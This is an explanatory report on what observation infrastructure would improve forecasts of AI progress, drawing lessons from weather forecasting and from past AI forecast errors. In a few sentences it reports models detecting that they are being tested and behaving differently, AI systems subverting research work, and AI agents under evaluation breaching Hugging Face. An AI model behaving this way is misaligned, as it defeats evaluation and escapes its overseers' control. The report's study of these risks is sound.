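# Which observation infrastructure would most improve forecasts of AI progress

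## Observing AI in order to forecast it

An AI trajectory is the change over time in how capable AI systems are, how much goes into making them, and how far their use and effects spread. Governments, companies and research groups forecast AI trajectories to decide, for instance, when to write safety rules or how many power stations to build. Every such forecast starts from what is known about AI today, and that knowledge is patchy. Companies know how many chips they run and how good their unreleased models are, while outsiders rely mostly on announcements, public tests and surveys. An AI observatory is any standing arrangement that repeatedly collects comparable data on AI, whoever runs it.

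Forecasters care mainly about six quantities. Compute is the processing power that developers use to build and run AI systems. Analysts often express it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak performance. Capability is what the systems can do. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, or with the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time skilled people need to do the task. AI's share of AI research may affect the other quantities, since capabilities may improve faster if AI does part of the research and development. The size of that speed-up is called the AI research acceleration. Adoption is how many people and firms use AI, and for what. Harm covers accidents and misuse, and employment covers jobs, hiring and pay.

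### Observation, model and forecast

An observation records how things stood at some date. A model is a rule for how they develop from there, and it may be a computer simulation, a line through past points or an unwritten hunch. A forecast applies the model to the observations to produce a statement that events can prove right or wrong.

Scenarios serve a different purpose from forecasts. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) set out four plausible courses for AI in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. GO-Science, the British government's science office, did something similar in *AI Scenarios 2030* and warned readers that its scenarios "are not predictions". Scenarios help officials test a policy against several futures, but they cannot turn out wrong the way a forecast can, so nobody can use them to find out whether better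 data would have helped.

Forecasts go wrong through state error, which is not knowing how things stand now, or model error, which is a wrong idea of how things will develop. Suppose a bathtub overflows at a depth of 50 centimetres and the water rises 2 centimetres a minute. If steam hides the surface and the person running the bath thinks the water is 20 centimetres deep when it is 30, they will expect it to overflow in 15 minutes when it will take 10. This is state error, and measuring the depth with a ruler would correct it. Now suppose they know the depth but don't realise that the sides slope outward, so the water rises more slowly as the tub fills. This is model error, and a single measurement at the start would not reveal it. Several readings taken a minute apart would, so a regular series of measurements is more useful than a single accurate measurement.

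The same arithmetic applies to AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If the length today is L₀ and it doubles every d months, it reaches a target L after d × log₂(L/L₀) months. With an illustrative starting point of 16 hours, a target of 512 hours is five doublings away, which takes 20 months at the fast rate and 35 at the slow rate. This gap comes from the model's uncertain doubling time, and it widens by three months with each further doubling needed to reach the target. If forecasters have the rate right but some company's unreleased system can already complete 32-hour tasks, the target date is one doubling earlier, or four to seven months, however distant the target.

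By this calculation, more accurate measurements of the present help most with forecasts for the next year or so, while longer-range forecasts need a long, consistent series of measurements from which to estimate the rate of progress. But this assumes the rate is constant. If AI does enough of its own development to shorten the doubling time, a small error in estimating AI's current share of AI research can become a large error in forecast dates. Errors in weather forecasts grow in the same way, and meteorologists have run experiments to measure how much each kind of observation reduces them.

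Observations can also mislead. The UN panel's report lists several reasons a test score may not reflect a model's real capability: the model may have memorised the answers, the test may be too easy to separate strong models from very strong ones, or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator moves before the quantity a forecaster cares about, and a lagging indicator moves after it. Building permits lead the number of new homes. Unemployment often keeps rising after a recession ends, so it lags the economy. For AI, the order runs roughly from inputs to effects. Companies order chips and train models on them, then customers buy access to the models and slowly reorganize their work around them, and payrolls change last, if at all. Whether a series leads or lags therefore depends on what is being forecast. Test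 scores, for example, lag capability but lead changes in employment.

Earlier signals are less reliable. A data centre under construction may end up training a much stronger model, serving chatbots, or standing half empty. A fall in hiring is clearer evidence, but it appears only after AI has already affected jobs.

AI's share of AI research is probably the hardest of the six quantities to see early. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that existing data, chiefly benchmarks, may not reflect how far automation has gone. They propose other measures, among them the capital share of research spending (roughly, what goes to machines rather than people), how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) classes metrics of this kind as lagging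 proxies, because scores on research tasks, gains in computing efficiency and the views of staff reflect automation that has already taken place. The same paper points out that nobody has settled what value of such a metric should count as too high, a problem that better data would not solve.

### Coverage, lead time, cost and access

Four criteria make it possible to compare a count of chips with a database of accidents.

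Coverage is the share of the relevant activity that an observatory sees. It is hard to calculate because the total is hard to know. The UN panel puts 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in the United States and 15% in China, but these figures reveal little about secret clusters. Where nobody has a total, two independent lists can supply an estimate, by the method that ecologists use to count fish. If one database held 200 incidents and another 150, with 50 in both, the likely total would be 200 × 150 / 50 = 600, and the first database would cover a third of it. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) notes that AI incident databases mostly draw on public channels. Their entries therefore overlap more than those of independent lists would, and the method overestimates their coverage.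 The usefulness of an observatory also depends on which part of the activity it sees. A small random sample of users can tell a forecaster more than data on half of all users, if that half all bought the same product.

Lead time is how long before an event or change the data give a usable signal. It equals how far ahead the measured quantity moves, minus the time needed to collect and publish the data, so it is negative for a lagging indicator. Researchers can measure it on past events by deciding in advance what would have counted as a signal, then finding the first day a reader could have seen it. A fair test also counts false alarms.

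Figures on the cost of observing AI are scarce. Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, lists £10.5 million before tax, over four years from April 2026, for a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. That is about £2.6 million a year, but it pays for better methods of testing and monitoring, so it doesn't show what a regular data series would cost. Monitoring also carries risks for the users and companies observed. Stein and colleagues point to users' privacy, since people may type personal details into a chatbot, and to the commercial value of knowing which industries use which product. They also warn that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality unless the incentives are right.

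Access means who may see the data, in what detail and how soon. It has no natural unit, but arrangements can be ranked from most to least open: raw data that anyone may download, published summaries, confidential sharing with a regulator, and records that never leave the company. How the data were obtained affects how useful they are. Voluntary cooperation is flexible and places little burden on companies, but Stein and colleagues note that it may bias the data towards the companies most willing to share. They point to the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, under which the statistics office can compel businesses to answer surveys.

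The criteria conflict. Promising companies secrecy may persuade more of them to take part, which raises coverage but narrows access. A government with private data might then forecast better than anyone else, but outsiders could not check whether it did.

### The proposal that governments should measure AI

In 2021, most governments had no regular data on AI. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic proposed that governments build the means to collect it. They compared this to how governments use inflation figures to manage an economy. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) repeated the comparison and extended it to COVID-19 dashboards.

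Whittlestone and Clark base their argument on the difference between measurement, which gathers information to reduce uncertainty about something, and monitoring, which repeats the measurement to show changes. Their example is facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project audited several companies' systems once and found that accuracy varied with gender and skin type. The next year the US standards institute, NIST, tested more than a hundred systems and found large demographic differences. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to make such periodic audits continuous.

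One proposal for government monitoring of AI covers both deployed systems, including their biases, failures and social impacts, and new capabilities. Governments could follow new capabilities through counts of research papers, benchmark scores and the maturity of techniques in fields such as medicine or security. The proposal also includes tracking compute, data and funding, since these inputs might give earlier warning than test scores or the study of deployed systems. Research on language models has tied capability to the amount of computation, so a government that knew where the large computers were running could guess who would build the next powerful system.

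The data were to serve six purposes: checking compliance with regulation, ranking products so that firms compete on fairness or safety, standardizing impact assessments, comparing countries, directing research funding, and giving early warning. Strictly speaking, only early warning is forecasting. A body built mainly to check compliance would collect more detail on each product than one built to forecast, and would be less concerned with keeping an unbroken data series.

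Of the eight pilot projects, five bear directly on the quantities that forecasters follow:

- competitions that show progress in a chosen field, such as industrial robots
- records of AI deployed for economically relevant tasks, as a guide to changes in jobs
- a national record of concrete harms
- adoption of AI, or spending on it, by sector
- the share of talent, compute and data that each actor controls

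The other three pilots were a survey of whom AI datasets represent, a comparison of national research strength, and funding for better assessment methods. No pilot measured how much AI research is done by AI.

Whittlestone and Clark worried most about a measurement office with no link to actual decisions, and advised starting small, with a named policy team as customer. They wanted governments to own the core data even where contractors did the work. A private sponsor can end a series of measurements when it loses interest, as one of their examples shows. Amazon ran an annual contest for warehouse robots from 2015 to 2017, then dropped it because, as they understood it, progress had disappointed the company.

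Under their proposal, governments would study what was on the market and seek no more access to corporate information than an ordinary customer has. That limit matters more now than it did then. By 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, private firms produced 91% of notable AI models, and leading developers have since begun to restrict the release of models that exceed their own risk thresholds, so ordinary customers never see those models.

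Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did not act, others would fill the gap, most likely privately funded bodies with narrow commercial aims. Private bodies did fill it, but several of the main ones are non-profits, such as Epoch AI, which counts chips and data centres, and METR, which tests advanced models. The commercial part of the prediction fits usage data best, since its publishers are often companies that sell AI, such as Clark's employer, Anthropic.

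### The call for a global observatory

Two years later, *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international version of the idea. Its model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has given governments an agreed account of climate science since 1988. The Carnegie Council, an ethics non-profit in New York, published the proposal a day after its concept note, *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023), had called for the immediate creation of such a body.

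Mulgan and colleagues proposed six areas of activity for the observatory. It would keep a standard worldwide database of incidents and a registry of the AI systems with the largest effects, ideally with rules for outside access to the models. It would pool basic facts on spending, geography and use, run working groups on AI's impact in fields such as labour and health, and draft options for regulation. Its annual report would include a rolling programme of predictions and scenarios, mostly for technologies two to three years from market. They wanted the observatory to work much faster than the climate panel.

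The climate panel is only a partial model for the proposed observatory. The panel assesses research but leaves measurement to weather services, satellites and ocean buoys, whereas the observatory would have done both. Forecasters lack data more than they lack synthesis, and a yearly synthesis can be no better than the data it draws on.

Nobody has built the observatory as one institution. Several bodies now do parts of its work, and the OECD does the largest share. Its AI Policy Observatory maintains standing tools and publishes pieces such as *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*.

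| Activity proposed in 2023 | Who does something like it now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Incident database | The OECD's incidents monitor, an MIT tracker and the independent AI Incident Database | One worldwide standard for reports |
| Registry of important systems | Some national efforts; voluntary company reports under the OECD's Hiroshima framework | A global list, with outside access to models |
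| Shared basic facts | OECD live data, Stanford University's AI Index, Epoch AI | Figures that companies keep to themselves |
| Working groups on impacts | The UN panel, in seven domains, and OECD programmes on work and health | Settled findings on jobs and productivity |
| Options for regulation | The OECD's policy database and toolkit | A global body with this task: the UN panel may not prescribe policy |
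| Annual report with predictions | The UN panel's report; OECD and British scenarios | Dated forecasts that readers can score |

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI comes closest to the original idea. It published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026, and its next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in May 2027, according to the *Preliminary Report*'s launch page. The panel can also move faster than that. On 21 September 2026 it issued its first thematic brief, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face that summer by AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI. Like the climate panel, though, it assesses evidence that others gather, and its mandate excludes military AI.

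Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of government institutes that test AI. The network took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the network's work as exchanging methods, with Britain as coordinator.

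Data on AI usage, and on capability and safety inside AI companies, still depend largely on the companies' goodwill. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found no common standard by which providers could analyse their usage records while protecting privacy, and providers have no usage records at all for models that people download and run on their own machines. Some disclosures about capability and safety are now compulsory, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

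## What better observation did for weather forecasts

Meteorologists have spent decades measuring how much observations improve forecasts. Dance (2025), writing for the University of Reading, credits the steady gains of recent decades to better methods of merging observations into forecasts and to the growing volume of observations. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, add better simulation of physical processes and the practice of running many forecasts side by side. The evidence favours this longer list for the Northern Hemisphere, but in the Southern Hemisphere observations accounted for most of the improvement.

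### How a weather forecast works

A forecast begins with an estimate of the current temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at each point of a grid that covers the globe. Weather stations, ships, aircraft and balloons measure some of these directly. Satellites mostly measure radiation, which depends on temperature and humidity. Polar-orbiting satellites fly less than 1,000 kilometres up and observe the whole globe in fine detail, but each one passes over a given place only once or twice a day. Geostationary satellites stay 36,000 kilometres above one point on the equator and observe the same region almost continuously, in less detail. Forecasters use tens of millions of observations a day, but many grid points still go unmeasured.

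Data assimilation fills the gaps by merging the observations with a short forecast. Forecasters take what the model predicted a few hours ago for the present moment, which they call the first guess, and move it towards the observations. How far they move it depends on how much error they expect in each. Take a single temperature, with a first guess b, an observation y, and typical errors σb and σo that are unrelated to each other. The best estimate is

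b + w(y − b), where w = σb² / (σb² + σo²).

If the first guess is 10°C with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer with a typical error of 1 degree reads 12°C, then the weight w on the reading is 0.8 and the estimate is 11.6°C. The estimate's typical error is about 0.9 degrees, smaller than either source's error.

Weather centres solve a much larger version of this problem. In the method called 4D-Var, the computer searches for the starting state that makes the model's run best fit all the observations over a window of, say, 12 hours. Because the model's equations link temperature to wind, data from a satellite that measures mainly temperature can correct the model's winds too.

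The model then runs forward from this state in small time steps. At each step, a computer solves equations for the motion of air, the conservation of mass, heat and the behaviour of gases. In 2015 the largest models did this at about half a billion points per step. Approximate formulas represent clouds, turbulence and other processes too small for the grid. Forecasting centres also run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, to see how much the results differ.

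The first guess comes from the model, so a better model improves the estimate of the present even when the instruments stay the same. State error therefore depends partly on model error, and nobody can divide the credit for better forecasts exactly between observations and models.

### A day of skill per decade

Weather forecasts for three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade, according to Bauer and colleagues, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Forecasters usually measure accuracy by how well a forecast predicts the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly five and a half kilometres up, because a map of this height shows the large-scale pattern that steers the weather below.

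Simmons and Hollingsworth (2001), in *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction*, found about the same rate in the Northern Hemisphere between 1990 and 2001, while Southern Hemisphere forecasts gained a day in only three years. They studied forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs one of the leading global models. Over four years, the typical error of its one-day forecasts fell from 13.4 to 9.1 metres in the north and from 19.7 to 10.7 metres in the south.

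Some years are easier to forecast than others, so scores can improve even if the forecasting system doesn't. To test for this, Simmons and Hollingsworth added up the gains that each change to the system had shown in trials before its introduction. The total nearly matched the fall in error that followed.

Another check is to compare forecasts with those from a frozen system. The European centre's ERA-Interim project ran one unchanged version of the forecasting system over past observations, so its scores change with the weather and the instruments but not with software improvements. Between mid-2011 and mid-2012 the centre's regular forecasts seemed to stop improving. *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts* (Thorpe, Bauer and colleagues, 2013) reports that the frozen system's scores dropped over the same months. The weather had probably become harder to predict, and the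 regular system was still improving relative to the frozen one.

### Dividing the credit

Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, put the frozen system to another use. If only the observations change, any lasting gain in its forecasts shows what the added observations contributed. To separate the remaining causes, they fitted a simple formula for the growth of forecast error, which in its usual form is

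dE/dt = (αE + S)(1 − E/E∞).

Here E is the error, α is the rate at which existing error grows, S is the error that the model's faults add, and E∞ is the ceiling that the error reaches once the forecast has lost all skill. Better starting conditions lower E at the start of the forecast, and a better model lowers S. This separation is imperfect because S can also include error that does not come from the model.

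Over 30 years of the European centre's forecasts, improvements to the model reduced the error most. Better starting conditions made a large contribution around 2000, and the growing number of observations contributed less. Källén and Magnusson note that the comparison leaves out the arrival of the satellites, because all the frozen system's forecasts date from the satellite era, and that it covers only the middle of the lower atmosphere outside the tropics. The method may also understate the contribution of observations because, as *ERA5 aids in forecast performance monitoring* points out, a frozen system cannot respond to some later changes in the instruments.

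Magnusson, Chen and colleagues (2019) later described the division more evenly in *Dependence on initial conditions versus model formulations for medium-range forecast error variations*, saying that the 2013 research found similar contributions from the model and from starting conditions. The two summaries can both be right if starting conditions improved largely through better assimilation and less through new instruments. The timing fits, because the European centre introduced the 4D-Var assimilation method in November 1997 and then began to feed raw microwave measurements from satellites directly into it.

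The 2019 study also separated the effect of the model from the effect of the starting conditions. Every fifth day for a year, the researchers ran an experimental American model twice, once from the European centre's starting conditions and once from the US weather service's. At five to seven days ahead, the American model with European starting conditions did about as well as the European model across each hemisphere, and both clearly beat the forecasts that began from American starting conditions. The two centres use much the same worldwide pool of observations, so the European advantage probably came mostly from how the European centre processed them.

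### The Southern Hemisphere

The Southern Hemisphere is mostly ocean, with few weather stations or balloons. *Global observations and forecast skill* (Bengtsson, Hodges and Froude, 2005) tested how this affected forecasts by reducing modern observations to what forecasters would have had before about 1950 (surface readings only) and from 1950 to 1979 (surface readings plus balloons and aircraft). A third set kept only the satellite and surface pressure observations. Each set was used to run 360 seven-day forecasts per season with the same modern model. The results below are for the winter of 1990–91, measured against forecasts that used nearly all the data.

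| Observations used | Northern Hemisphere | Southern Hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| Surface readings only | Starts with as much error as the full system has on day 6 | Little skill from the start |
| Surface, balloons and aircraft | Loses about 6 hours of skill | Starts with as much error as the full system has after 3.5 days |
| Satellites and surface pressure | Loses about 24 hours of skill | Loses about 12 hours of skill |

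In the Northern Hemisphere, balloons and aircraft were nearly enough. Bengtsson and colleagues also cite a project that ran a modern system on northern observations from 1950 to 1970 and produced forecasts that stayed useful about two days longer than those made at the time. In the Southern Hemisphere, they judge that no model could have done much with the pre-satellite data, and they attribute the huge gains there mainly to satellites.

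Even in the Southern Hemisphere, satellites alone were not enough, and forecasts there took about two decades of some satellite coverage to catch up with those in the north. In the early 1980s, a southern three-day forecast was only a little better than a northern five-day one. The hemispheres converged after 1999, which Bauer and colleagues take as a sign that variational assimilation, the family of methods that includes 4D-Var, was making effective use of satellite data. The instruments had also improved by then.

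The common claim about observation is therefore right for the Southern Hemisphere but overstated for the Northern Hemisphere. New observations help most where forecasters had almost none, provided someone has a method for using them. By this reasoning, a count of something only AI companies can now see would help AI forecasters more than a more precise measure of something they already track.

Bengtsson and colleagues also describe a problem with how forecasts are scored. Weather centres usually check a forecast against their own later estimate of the atmosphere. Where observations are sparse, that estimate comes mostly from the same model as the forecast, so the two agree even when both are wrong. With no observations, every forecast would look perfect. This explains an odd earlier finding that Southern Hemisphere forecasts were more accurate in the 1950s than 20 years later. AI forecasters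 face the same problem if they score a forecast against an estimate that relies on the same assumptions.

### Putting a value on an instrument

A new satellite instrument typically costs more than $100–500 million to develop, launch and maintain, according to Cucurull, Anthes and colleagues (2024), in *Observing System Simulation Experiments (OSSEs) in Support of Next-Generation NOAA Satellite Constellation*. (NOAA is the US agency that runs the national weather service.) Because instruments are so expensive, governments want evidence before buying them, and meteorologists have developed several ways to provide it.

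In a data-denial experiment, researchers remove one kind of real observation, rerun the data assimilation and the forecasts, and measure how much worse the forecasts get. The result reflects the whole effect of losing those observations, including how far other instruments make up for them. But each question needs a separate rerun, which takes a lot of computing, and the method only works for instruments that already exist.

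Sensitivity methods work backwards from the error of a single forecast, usually 24 hours ahead, to estimate how much each observation increased or reduced it. One calculation covers every instrument, but it measures their value over the next day and reveals little about forecasts a week ahead.

To estimate how much an unbuilt instrument would improve forecasts, researchers run an observing system simulation experiment. They let a detailed weather model run freely for months and treat its output as the real atmosphere. They then simulate readings of this atmosphere from existing and proposed instruments, add realistic errors, and feed the readings to a different forecasting system. Because they know the true state of the simulated weather, they can measure the forecast error exactly. A 2017 US law requires NOAA to run such experiments before acquiring a major observing system, or buying major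 new commercial data, with a lifetime cost above $500 million.

Cucurull and colleagues used the technique to compare satellite fleets for the years after 2030. Increasing the number of polar satellites from 2 to 12, so that they revisit each place more often, improved forecasts most, but at a large cost. Adding many more radio occultation readings also helped. These come from small receivers that record how navigation signals bend as they pass through the atmosphere. An earlier simulation raised the number of readings from about 3,300 a day to 100,000. The first increase, to 25,000, helped most, but forecasts kept improving up to 100,000. The results depend on how realistic the invented weather is, so Cucurull and colleagues trust the ranking of options more than the size of each gain.

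AI forecasters could borrow this technique. They could invent a plausible history of AI, generate the chip counts and test scores that an observatory would have reported, and see which series best helped a forecaster predict the rest of that history. The answer would depend heavily on the assumptions behind the invented history, even more than it does for weather.

### Losing the polar satellites

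Around 2012, weather agencies feared a gap in satellite coverage because delays and cost overruns had held up the next American polar satellites. McNally (2012), in *Observing System Experiments to Assess the Impact of Possible Future Degradation*, estimated how such a gap would affect forecasts. The baseline included one American and one European polar satellite, represented by instruments already in orbit, plus geostationary satellites and ordinary surface, balloon and aircraft data. McNally used the European centre's system to rerun two forecasts a day for the winter of 2009–10, 178 cases in all, with one or both polar satellites missing.

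Without either satellite, forecasts for Europe and North America became about 10% less accurate, a loss of roughly 12 hours of skill. In the Southern Hemisphere the loss was about 30%, or 24 hours. At the historical rate of improvement, one day of skill per decade, these losses would undo about five years of progress in the north and ten in the south.

Losing one satellite did little harm, since the other largely made up for it. Over North America, losing the American satellite made almost no difference to forecasts as long as the European one kept flying. This is probably because readings near the end of the assimilation window count most, and at that point the European satellite was crossing the North Pacific, upwind of North America.

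Tests that remove one source at a time therefore undervalue sources that can replace each other. If forecasters lost one of two good estimates of the world's AI chips, their forecasts might hardly get worse. Each estimate would then look nearly worthless, although losing both would make the forecasts much worse.

Results were less consistent for the three individual storms McNally examined. For heavy snow in northern Europe in December 2009, all versions of the system gave similar warnings. For a snowstorm that hit Washington two days later, the full system gave a very good forecast three days ahead and the version without polar satellites gave none. For the windstorm Xynthia in February 2010, the version without polar satellites gave some good indication of the storm, but the forecasts were too inconsistent to support a conclusion.

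The best-known case is Hurricane Sandy, which struck New Jersey in October 2012. Five days ahead, the European centre correctly predicted that the storm would turn sharply west into the coast. In *The Role of Satellite Data in the Forecasting of Hurricane Sandy*, McNally, Bonavita and Thépaut (2013) withheld different sets of satellite data from the assimilation for five days, starting on 20 October, then reran the forecast from 25 October. Without geostationary satellites, the forecast landfall was still almost right. Without polar satellites, which supplied about 90% of the observations, the forecast storm remained out at sea and later hit Maine, some 800 kilometres to the north. The main cause was a low-pressure area over the North Pacific that the system without polar data had made one or two hectopascals too weak. That error grew as it travelled east.

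Removing any single type of polar instrument did not reproduce the failure. Better assimilation also recovered much of the loss. When the researchers recalculated the expected error of the first guess for the poorer network, it rose by half on average, so the system gave more weight to the remaining observations. The five-day forecast was then almost as good as the original. The same fix barely helped the forecast launched a day later, so results from a single case can depend heavily on luck.

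NOAA publicised the Sandy result in December 2012, while the American satellite programme was in trouble. In Freedman (2012), *Sans Polar Satellites, Sandy Forecasts Would've Suffered*, Peter Bauer of the European centre warns against judging future satellites on one storm, and some critics suspect that NOAA chose dramatic events to win money from Congress. The American forecasting model had missed Sandy's path five days ahead even though it had all the satellite data. The meteorologist Ryan Maue thought NOAA should find out why, and Cliff Mass of the University of Washington argued that it spent too much on satellites and too little on computing. Bauer's warning also applies to any argument for an AI observatory based on one surprise it would have caught.

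### Better models make observations more valuable

Privé and Errico (2013), in *The role of model and initial condition error in numerical weather forecasting*, used simulated weather to test how the value of observations depends on the forecasting model. In some runs, a different model generated the weather, so the forecasting model had faults, as in reality. In others, the same model generated both the weather and the forecasts, so the forecasting model was perfect.

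Adding realistic errors to the observations hardly changed a faulty model's forecasts, but it made a perfect model's forecasts for several days ahead substantially worse. In another run, the faulty model used data from a nearly ideal worldwide network of balloons. This cut the error in the starting state by more than half compared with a realistic network, but the model's faults then quickly made the forecast worse over the first day or two.

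Machine learning has since allowed a similar test with real data. In February 2025 the European centre (ECMWF) began regular use of a forecasting model that had learned from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. In 2026 it published a comparison of how missing data affects forecasts from this model and the older physics-based one. The researchers ran assimilation for two three-month periods in 2022–23, each time leaving out one of four groups of observations: all surface, balloon and aircraft data; satellite microwave data; satellite infrared data; or radio occultation data. Both models then made ten-day forecasts from the same starting states.

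With all the data, the machine-learned model's errors were mostly 10–25% smaller than the physics-based model's. It usually also lost more accuracy when data were removed, and at least twice as much for five-day forecasts of winds high over the tropics. The machine-learned model had also improved most on the physics-based one in the tropics, which fits the idea that starting errors matter more in a more accurate model. But it may also have lost accuracy because the depleted starting states looked unlike the weather it was trained on, and the researchers think this may matter more for some of the data. The losses were modest. The largest was about six hours of skill at day five, much less than the machine-learned model had gained over the physics-based one.

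These denial experiments miss one large benefit of observation. Machine-learned models train on decades of archived observations, which the physics-based system has merged into a continuous record. Withholding balloon data from today's forecast shows what it contributes to the forecast's starting state, but not what past balloon data contributed to the model's training. Dance notes that nobody yet knows how to measure the contribution to training. For AI, where forecasters have short records and weak models, observations may contribute more through training than through the starting state.

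### Where the comparison with AI fails

Weather forecasters know the equations that govern the atmosphere. Around 1900 scientists proposed that the laws of physics could predict the weather, and the task since then has largely been to solve those equations in enough detail. There are no comparable equations for how chips and research effort produce AI capability, or how capability leads to job losses. Model error therefore probably accounts for a larger share of the mistakes in AI forecasts than in weather forecasts, especially at long range. If so, Privé and Errico's results suggest that more accurate measurements of current conditions would help AI forecasts less than the history of weather forecasting implies.

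Errors in weather forecasts also stop growing after about three weeks, when a forecast is roughly as wrong as a guess drawn from the usual weather for the season. AI has no usual state to return to, so an error in the forecast rate of progress can keep growing for years.

Weather forecasters learn quickly whether they were right. Bauer and colleagues call it a fundamental advantage that the field's skill "is objectively evaluated daily and globally". McNally's test covered a single winter and had 178 cases, and McNally still wanted a longer one. A question such as when AI will do half of AI research has one answer, so even a hundred forecasters answering it provide only one test of whether their data helped. METR's inside view of Anthropic amounted to an accidental denial experiment for AI, but a controlled one would need many short-range questions and two groups of forecasters with different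 data.

Finally, AI forecasters face three problems that weather forecasters do not. Developers keep their strongest models private, some models can tell when they are being tested, and people may change the outcome by acting on a forecast. Parts of the atmosphere are hard to reach, but nobody conceals them, and clouds do not behave differently when a satellite passes. Residents may leave a coast because of a hurricane warning, but their leaving does not stop the hurricane. In contrast, a company that reads a forecast of a chip shortage may order more chips, and a government that reads a forecast of serious harm may restrict the models that would have caused it.

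## Where forecasts of AI progress have gone wrong

Until recently, few people checked whether forecasts of AI had come true. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US research organisation RAND, cites an analysis of 95 past predictions about when AI would match human intelligence. The experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like older predictions that had already failed.

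Several groups have since made forecasts precise enough to score. Some predicted too much progress and others too little. Some of these misses came from state error and some from model error. Other forecasts answered questions worded so loosely that two fair readers could score the same forecast differently, a problem meteorologists rarely face.

### An expert survey that moved 13 years

AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave even odds that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform people at every task, would arrive by 2060. When Katja Grace and colleagues ran a similar survey a year later, the median answer was 2047. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who were answering an easier version of the question, moved their forecast from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

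It is too early to check the dates forecast in the two surveys, but a 13-year change in one year suggests that the first date rested on little evidence. Part of the change probably corrected an error about the current state of AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, so respondents to the second knew about a system that only insiders could have known about during the first.

The wording of the question mattered more. The same surveys also asked when AI would fully automate human labour. The median answer moved from 2164 to 2116, which was still 69 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence. Sarma and colleagues point out that businesses need time to adopt the technology before full automation, but they also treat the gap as evidence that framing sways respondents. Even with the definition held fixed, a change of framing can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years,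 about as much as the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved between the surveys. Better data on chips or test scores would not have closed the 69-year gap, since the same group of people gave both answers.

Narrower forecasts have the same problem. A two-year scorecard of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* marks him wrong on open models, which anyone can download. The grader concedes that the claim still holds if it means only that the very best models stay private, but chose the broader reading because the essay's policy conclusions depend on it.

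### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 people. Some were experts in the relevant fields and the others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on short-range questions. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what then happened in AI.

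| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Test scores at the start of the tournament were public, so most of this was model error. The forecasters knew roughly where AI stood but expected it to improve more slowly than it did. They were too optimistic about green energy, so the error wasn't simply pessimism about technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

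Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting experiment of 2021 to 2023, which Sarma and colleagues describe, suggests that a longer series of scores would have helped some forecasters. AI researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. Both groups saw the same results, but by the second year the researchers' forecasts had improved while the superforecasters' were still too low.

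Across the tournament, a formula that extended the current trend beat the individual forecasters. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no sign that it beat the trend line. This is weaker evidence for trend lines in AI than it looks, because many of the 38 questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

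### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025, a group of forecasters including Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. Unlike most scenarios, it included numerical predictions with dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), the group's own assessment, estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

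| Quantity | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

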